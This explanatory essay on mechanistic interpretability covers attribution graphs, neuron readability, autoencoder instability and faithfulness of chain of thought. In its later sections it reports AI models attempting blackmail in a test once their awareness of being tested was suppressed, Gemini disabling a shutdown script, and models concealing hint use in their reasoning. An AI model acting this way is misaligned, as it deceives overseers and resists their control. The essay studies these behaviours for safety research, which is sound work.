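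The attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other. If one feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.2, the arrow between them has a strength of 0.6. Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to the total that determines whether it becomes active. Each token has around a hundred active features, so even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program deletes the less important features, typically nine out of ten, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows remain. People then group related features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups.

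Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model correctly completed the abbreviation with "DAG". The graph connected each letter to the right word but showed almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mattered mainly by directing attention, an effect their method leaves out.

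### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model works this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or has learned from similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to go with "Austin", without involving Texas.

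In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital" because it makes the names of capitals more likely. This group and the Texas features both fed into a group labelled "say Austin". The graph also had a direct route from Dallas to "say Austin", so both hypotheses were partly right, at least for the replacement model.

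Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Claude itself, pushing the Dallas features well below their normal activation. The Texas features weakened, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model continued with something other than a capital. These results fit the diagram. The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before running the experiments, so they could not adjust them to suit the outcome.

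In the most convincing test, researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model relied only on a remembered link between Dallas and Austin. Similar swaps worked for places that are not American states, though some required a stronger intervention.

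Some confirmations in these experiments are weak evidence, because the researchers hold activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the effects that the graph predicts there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later traced the same steps, from city to state to capital, through a language model's ordinary neurons without a replacement model, and could steer the intermediate steps.

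The method can also produce results that researchers didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to write rhyming verse by improvising each line and finding a rhyme at the end. For a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed how the second line ended, while changing them at any other token had no effect. They found features like these in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the replacement model lacks features for some of the words it plans.

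Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also say that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A programmer trying to explain a puzzling answer can therefore expect the method to fail more often than not. The published cases do show that a commercial language model contains some steps that people can find, describe and change.

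### Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and replacement models because they had largely given up on interpreting neurons directly. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely appear together.

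*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the researchers who made the cat-and-car neuron famous. The essay instead describes the neuron as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. "V shapes" gets these cases right, whereas "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to pool tables and suggests that the neuron would respond similarly to different animals' faces.

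Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata takes this to mean that the original neurons were hard to interpret because of an ordinary failure of learning, which had little to do with a shortage of neurons. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts rather than more mixed ones, such as a single neuron for cars instead of separate neurons for many kinds of car.

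For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of the poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and between 2 and 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem mixed began with one idea and expanded from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another case from the essay, a neuron that responded to "pr", to apparently random strings of characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. The strings were words with "pr" in encoded form, and the Bengali words began with the same sound when transliterated.

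These figures are far higher than the one from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but thezvi objects that the two numbers are not comparable. The older one came from GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has now looked at that model again and found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Both results for GPT-2 XL describe the same model, but they use different standards. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* cites yet another measure, the share of neurons for which a person can quickly find a clear hypothesis. It was 35 per cent in ordinary models and rose to 60 per cent when researchers changed the fixed function inside each neuron. The results range from 1.7 to 90 per cent, probably as much because the measures differ as because the neurons do. Cammarata agrees that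 the exact share depends on what counts as one thing and on whether one includes a neuron's weak activations.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used stricter measurements to study a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on every run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its performance depends mostly on the few strong activations. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

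Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "American geography" would rule most of it out. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with those a model predicted, token by token, from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what matters about these neurons. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

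Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Most work on neurons had focused on what makes them respond, but Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation. The researchers used the J-Lens to translate these lists into words, and tested the translations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers.

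One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, so its effect is the same even though the topics seem unrelated. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The contributions also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which earlier researchers had doubted.

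Facts were spread across neurons, as the older view held, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. Still, the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader can follow what they do. Arora and colleagues had already found in January that a circuit made of neurons need be no larger than one made of autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject.

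Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is not persuaded that much has changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda finds the work interesting but thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and he considers several of its examples polysemantic. The "John" neuron, for instance, has one meaning if we define meaning by the word it promotes, but two if we define it by what the model is writing about. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in a neuron, from superposition, which is only one of several possible explanations for it. Cammarata may therefore be right that superposition was the wrong explanation for the cat-and-car neuron, even if many other neurons do mix unrelated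 things.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that neurons in combination may do something nobody would guess from their separate descriptions. This objection matters more than his other one to a programmer who wants to know what a whole model will do. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and there are far more larger groups. Interacting branches cause the same difficulty in hand-written software, and nobody has yet shown that neurons interact more simply.

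The dispute is therefore more about how much work it takes to read the inside of a network than about whether any of it can be read. If the newer view is right, programmers can study the network directly without training a second one to translate it, which removes a possible source of error. The 2026 results make this approach look considerably more promising than it did two years earlier, though most come from two groups and concern individual neurons.

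### What tests would have missed

Looking inside a network can reveal a weakness that no tester had thought of. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image classifier that could tell woks from frying pans. When researchers mapped the activations behind this distinction, they saw the expected differences in shape, but also noodles. The classifier had apparently learned that noodles are more common in woks. By pasting noodles into the corner of frying pan pictures, the researchers fooled it 45 per cent of the time. An ordinary test set could have missed this weakness, because it might have contained thousands of frying pans but no noodles.

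Interpretability research can also help distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one that still contains it but doesn't show it on tests. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. A model can fail those questions while still containing the knowledge, which someone might recover with the right prompt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models after such "unlearning" and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

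In the same work, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had trained into a model, and Shone and Dunlap tried it on cases that included emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Such a method would be most valuable for subliminal learning, because a tester would have no reason to suspect it. On the more routine task of detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. So a programmer who already knows what to look for, and has examples of it, will often do better with a conventional classifier.

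Perhaps the most important use of interpretability is to check whether a test result means what it seems to mean. Anthropic has tested its models in an invented office where they could blackmail a supervisor. According to The Decoder, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was processing the scenario's e-mails, before it had written anything, the J-Lens showed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". When researchers disabled those patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had depended partly on signs that the situation was not real. Even ten thousand such tests without blackmail would have been poor evidence of how the model would behave in a real office, and its answers alone would not have revealed this.

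Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found something similar when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their tool uses one language model to turn a list of activations into a written description and another to try to rebuild the activations from the description alone. According to some descriptions, Claude thought it was being evaluated, although it had not written this. A programmer can read such a description as easily as a code comment. But training rewarded the two models only for rebuilding the activations and did not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked the descriptions by other methods.

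## Whether interpretability gives direct access or a further inference

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their descriptions of Claude's activations by other methods, and a sceptic could say that the same is true of all interpretability work. On this view, programmers who used to infer what a model does from samples of its answers now infer it from samples of its activations, using tools that can also be wrong. Their knowledge of the model is still statistical and no more direct than before.

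A sceptic can point out that researchers fit many of these tools to data, that people or language models supply the labels, and that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. These points are all true to some extent, but how much they matter depends on how much the results vary, which researchers have recently begun to measure.

### Explanations as fitted models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the most exact version of the statistical view. It treats an explanation as a simple model of a complicated one. The explanation, e, should correctly answer questions about the network, such as what the output would be if someone switched off a certain neuron. Researchers decide what kind of explanation they will accept, such as a circuit or a probe, put n questions to the network, and look for the explanation with the lowest average error:

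L(e) = (1/n) Σ D(aⱼ, eⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the network's actual answer to question j, eⱼ is the answer the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference between them. This formula is the empirical risk that a training program minimises for a spam filter, except that questions about a network replace the e-mails.

A fitted explanation can therefore fail in all the ways a fitted filter can. The sample may be too small, the network may be too complicated for the kind of explanation the researchers allow, or several explanations may have the same low error. Researchers can also measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example when they treat a probe's accuracy as proof that the network uses the information the probe detects.

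A programmer can learn some facts about a network without fitting a statistical model. She can calculate exactly what switching off a neuron does on one prompt, and has to estimate the effect only for prompts she hasn't run.

### Features that change with the random draw

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as sums of a few features. It is itself a trained network, so it starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a 160-million-weight Pythia model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. A program then paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, to make the paired features as similar as possible.

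They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They compared the weights that detect a feature and the weights that write it back, and counted the feature as shared if both cosines were at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent.

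Many of the unshared features seemed meaningful, since they had clear descriptions that predicted well when they would be active. Each run therefore misses features that another run would have found. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. A programmer who finds no feature for lying in her model can't conclude much, because a run with a different random seed might have found one.

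*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a less gloomy account. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each autoencoder's features reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of the autoencoders or in almost none. The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, mattered much less than the stable ones. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction of the activations or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned fragments of words in 38.9 per cent of cases, against 11.3 per cent for the stable ones.

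Taken together, though, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the space of possible activations as those from another, so they weren't just noise. Autoencoders may cover the same region but divide it up differently, just as two surveyors can describe a field correctly with grids laid at different angles. If this also holds for larger models, a programmer can trust a claim about such a region more than a claim about any one unstable feature in it. But to find out which features are stable, she has to train several autoencoders.

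### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The scientists wanted to show that a scan measures so many places that some will pass a statistical test by chance. If researchers test 1,000 quantities that are pure noise at the usual 5 per cent level, about 50 will look significant.

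*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe could use the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to distinguish favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but even random weights give different words different activations, so the probe could learn the distinction itself.

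Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers measured how well it could use the descriptions to recognise where the features were active. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a different random input.

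The descriptions of the random networks' features were true, but they didn't describe anything learned in training. Those features tended to respond to one token or a few, and it is easy to predict where a feature will be active if it responds only to the word "the". In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they represented something more abstract. The usual score doesn't measure how abstract a feature is, so a programmer who relies on it may mistake facts about the text for facts about what the model has learned.

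Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a different control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of whether researchers could make precise changes to the model by changing features, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

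The comparison shows that a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model really uses. The result is slightly less damning than it looks, though, because these features still had room to learn a good deal. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to that direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

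Korznikov and his co-authors also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features so they could compare an autoencoder's features with the true ones. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally take as a sign that the method works.

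### Two explanations of one network

More data and better scores won't settle the matter if a network really does permit several explanations. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. Its output is

½[ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)] + ½[ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1)]

and it answers yes if the output is above ¼. The bracket on the left equals 1 if a is on without b, or b without a. The bracket on the right equals 1 if at least one input is on but not both. These are two ways of picking out the same inputs, so each half contributes ½ when the answer should be yes and 0 when it should be no.

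If a researcher removes the right half of the network, the left half still gets every answer right, and the researcher may report that the network detects one input without the other. A colleague who removes the left half instead will find that the right half also gets every answer right, and will report a different method in a different part of the network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a small network that had learned this task, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own, then tried to read each neuron as a simple logical operation. Often more than one reading is possible. For example, a neuron that outputs a + b can be read as "or" if any value above 0 counts as yes, and as "and" if only 2 does. They rejected any reading that didn't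 fit those of the connected neurons, but an average of 535.8 remained for each circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

When they trained many such networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. None of the networks had exactly one explanation of this kind.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models. The networks had only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise, so an explanation had very little behaviour to match. Networks trained on several tasks at once also permitted fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, and a language model learns far more than four. But a bigger network doesn't automatically avoid the problem. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that could tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

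### Circuits that change with the examples

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use a program to estimate how much each connection matters for a task, averaged over some examples, and keep the most important ones as the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the result depends on the examples. They studied GPT-2 and two small Llama models on three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, they drew 100 random samples from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit in each one.

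They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 14, the index is 14/26, or about 0.54. The average over the models and tasks was 0.561. It was about 0.8 when they reworded the prompts or generated new data sets, so the circuits weren't arbitrary. But changing two settings of the search program could alter the circuit more than changing the data did. For one task, changing these settings produced a circuit whose index with the typical one was only 0.086.

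Part of the variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2, where the researchers could calculate a connection's effect exactly for each prompt, the effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The fast approximations that people normally use increased the variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes guarantees of stability, likewise notes that replacing the examples with others that represent the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

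Some of the instability may come from small samples and rough approximations, which researchers can improve, and Méloux and colleagues don't claim that it proves several explanations are equally good. They suggest that people who publish a circuit should also report how much it changes when they resample the data, and they tentatively propose a minimum average overlap of 0.8.

### Interventions and controls

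Interpretability researchers can change any part of a network as precisely as they like, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. This gives them a great advantage over neuroscientists.

Researchers can often use interventions to decide between explanations that fit the same answers. Both researchers who studied the network with two halves looked only at whether it answered yes or no. If they look at the output itself, they will see it fall from 1 to ½ whichever half they remove, and can conclude that the network uses both methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking more detailed questions like this when several routes in a network lead to the same answer. However, an intervention can mislead, because it may put a network into a state it never enters by itself and activate a route it doesn't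 normally use.

Researchers can use untrained networks as controls, which few other scientists can make so easily. Suppose they apply the same probe to a trained network and to 20 copies with random weights, and the trained network gets the best score. If training had made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. For probes, such a comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects look much smaller. It only rules out the possibility that training made no difference, but researchers can rule out other explanations by using partly trained networks or randomising a single layer.

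More than one explanation may survive even good experiments, and people disagree about how bad this would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network's internal steps are the only explanation of its output. They call a researcher's account faithful to the extent that it matches both those steps and the output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study the same animal as a system of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these descriptions is more real than the others. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene, which may depend on people's goals.

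This is a good reply to the complaint that autoencoders of different sizes give coarser or finer lists of features, but it doesn't apply to every disagreement. Descriptions of organs and cells are compatible because organs consist of cells, whereas the claim that a network relies only on its left half contradicts the claim that it relies only on its right. Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicts of this sort by keeping the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed when they counted explanations.

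### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

At the end of November 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for research that serves a specific safety goal and that people can test on current models.

The team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains that researchers fool themselves easily and need a "proxy task", an objective test of whether they are making progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make the reconstructions more accurate without using more features, and learned little from this about whether the features were useful. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had expected probes built on features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary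 probes, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers autoencoders good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but gave research on them a lower priority.

The essay's main example also concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0. Researchers then edited its activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The experiment didn't require a complete explanation of the model, or even proof that the direction was the only way to represent being tested. Autoencoders did no better here than this simple method.

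A partial explanation can therefore be adequate for a purpose, but someone still has to show that it is. In the Sonnet case, a useful control would be to subtract an unrelated direction of the same size and see whether the model also behaves worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a test of usefulness without a control can still produce spurious findings. A method that works for one purpose may also fail for another, so programmers have to repeat the check when the purpose changes.

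Some readers of the essay were unhappy with the new direction. One argued that nobody can predict what the most important discoveries will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its future uses. The team concedes that this might be true and would like some researchers to continue with basic science. It also says it can't rule out that more ambitious methods would succeed with more time. The 2026 work on individual neurons is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

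### Asking the model

Programmers can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The explanation is a kind of testimony, and with a human witness they would want to know whether the witness was honest and in a position to know. The same learned function produces the model's answer and its explanation, but training may have done nothing to make the explanation match how the model reached the answer.

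Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features gave the rough size of the sum, somewhere in the nineties, while others used the 6 and the 9 to get its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. It had presumably learned this description from the many texts that explain addition this way. The researchers' account of the features is also an inference, so the conflict is between two indirect sources, but they could test their account by changing the features.

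Reasoning models might give more reliable accounts of how they reach an answer, since they write out a chain of thought first and can use it in doing so. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that favoured a particular answer, and checking whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint when it changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

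Other tests have given higher figures. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young repeated Anthropic's kind of test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hints, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer learns much less about the hints' influence.

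Such rates also depend on the method used to judge faithfulness. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, and their overall rates spread over 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone, two of the methods matched each other hardly more often than chance. Researchers often use one model to judge whether another model's self-reports are faithful.

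Tests with hints work because the researchers planted the cause and so know what a faithful account must mention. They rarely know this about an ordinary answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and supports each with a different argument. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

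An unreliable chain of thought can still give researchers ideas to test. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The chain of thought suggested that the model did this because it was unclear which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When the team changed the prompt to make clear that shutting down took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The chain of thought alone provided only a plausible explanation, and the result of changing the prompt was good evidence for it.

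### Putting activations into words

A model may describe itself correctly without looking inward, because its training data included a lot of text about language models. Williams and colleagues describe how philosophers distinguished accurate self-description from looking inward, and how researchers turned that distinction into an experiment. The researchers test whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. If it can, the first model has some information about itself that others can't get from its outputs.

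In 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey altered a model's activations to see whether the model would report the change. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the results are evidence that a model can detect interference with its internal state, but not that it has direct access to what the interference was about.

In December 2025 Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested the oracles on models to which fine-tuning had added some fact or tendency that didn't appear in the text the model was processing. The oracles could often recover it, although their own training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. The test is fairly demanding because an oracle can't find the answer by guessing what the text is about. But it covers only facts and tendencies that researchers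 have planted and know how to ask about.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no correct descriptions to train on. They trained two models together, one to describe activations and the other to rebuild them from the descriptions. The models could develop a private code, in which the choice of words carries information beyond their ordinary meaning, much as lists of numbers carried a preference for owls. A researcher could check for this by rewording a description without changing its meaning. If the rebuilt activations became much less accurate, the wording must have carried some of the information.

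Such descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but they don't necessarily give the programmer more direct access to the network. She has to trust a learned function to describe the activations and then decide what the description implies about behaviour. The description's fluency doesn't help with either step and may make her less inclined to check.

### How many inferences remain

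Suppose a programmer wants to know whether her model reached "Austin" by way of Texas. If she has only an attribution graph, she must assume that the features in it don't depend on a random draw, that the label "Texas" is right, and that the replacement model works like the original. If these assumptions are independent and she gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that all three hold is about 0.65. Working with the model's own neurons, as several groups did in 2026, would remove the first and third assumptions, but she would still have to assume that the label is right.

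Now suppose she replaces Texas with California inside the original model. She expects this to produce "Sacramento" 80 per cent of the time if her account is right and 2 per cent of the time if it is wrong. If it does, the odds that the account is right rise 40-fold, from about 1.8:1 to about 74:1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent. How she arrived at the account then hardly matters. If she had taken it from the model's own explanation and given it only a 20 per cent chance of being right, the same result would raise that to about 91 per cent.

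Although its numbers are invented, the calculation illustrates the sceptic's mistake. A programmer who successfully intervenes on the original network can bypass most of the inferences that features, labels, circuits and self-descriptions add, even if her set of features isn't the only possible one. If she stops before intervening, she may know less than someone who has only tested the model's answers, because she may believe an explanation that a random network would have supported equally well.

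The Dallas experiment can't help a programmer choose between two accounts that both predict "Sacramento". It also covers only one city, so to claim that the model generally finds capitals this way, she has to test other cities and generalise from them. She can check the trigonometric account of modular addition against all 12,769 sums, so she doesn't need to generalise to others. With a chatbot, she would have to estimate how often her explanation holds, just as she estimates how often a spam filter is right.

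## Whether indirect knowledge of a model is enough

Most people who rely on a blood test know nothing about its chemistry, and scientists routinely study things they can observe only with instruments. So programmers may not lose anything important if they know most of a large model's behaviour only from tests and inference. That depends on whether they want to trust the model's output, understand the model, control it or answer for what it does.

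### Microscopes and black holes

In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking argues with a sceptic who believes in the photograph a microscope produces but not in the tiny thing it shows. Hacking replies that biologists do more than look, since they also inject fluid into one part of a cell and watch it arrive there. Small spots in blood platelets, called dense bodies, appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work on different physical principles. It would be a preposterous coincidence for both instruments to show the spots if they weren't real. Finally, technicians draw a grid with lettered squares and shrink it until nobody can see the letters. The letters reappear under the microscope, and people know that the image is right because they made the grid.

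All three arguments have counterparts in research on trained networks. Researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California and got "Sacramento", which is something like injecting the fluid. Others have traced the steps from city to state to capital both with a replacement model and through ordinary neurons, which is like using two microscopes. Researchers also train a known fact into a model to see whether a tool can find it, which is like making the grid themselves.

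The analogy with microscopy is weakest where it depends on the instruments being independent. An electron beam and a fluorescent dye have little in common, but the language model that labels a feature and the one that scores the label may have been trained on much the same text. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same faults.

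*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together work like one Earth-sized dish with most of its surface missing. Many different images would fit its data, so astronomers use programs that fill the gaps with general assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth. They ran several of these programs on data from two giant black holes. The results strongly favoured a ring, but the bright spots on it moved when they changed the method. They therefore trust the ring and treat the spots' positions as by-products of the method.

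Neural networks could do this work faster, and Doboszewski and Elder set conditions for trusting one without seeing how it works. Its training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and astronomers should track any bias their choices introduce. They should also test the network on cases where they already have results from other methods. If they use it beyond those cases, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

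A search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images shows how scientists can use a model they know only indirectly. 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which were used to train a classifier. The classifier then identified 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them, or about 68 per cent. They could rely on the confirmed trails without knowing how the classifier had recognised them. But they were relying on their own checks as much as on the classifier, and they could not learn from those checks how many trails it had missed.

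PRIMO, a method that produced a much sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, meets these standards less well. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, whose mass the researchers chose partly based on the first image of the M87 black hole. That first image came from the same observations as PRIMO's, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than agreement between two microscopes.

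No single simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy fits all 11 facts that astronomers have drawn from observation, and they can't tell which assumption is wrong. Doboszewski and Elder consider this opacity, which has nothing to do with machine learning, the most troubling in the field.

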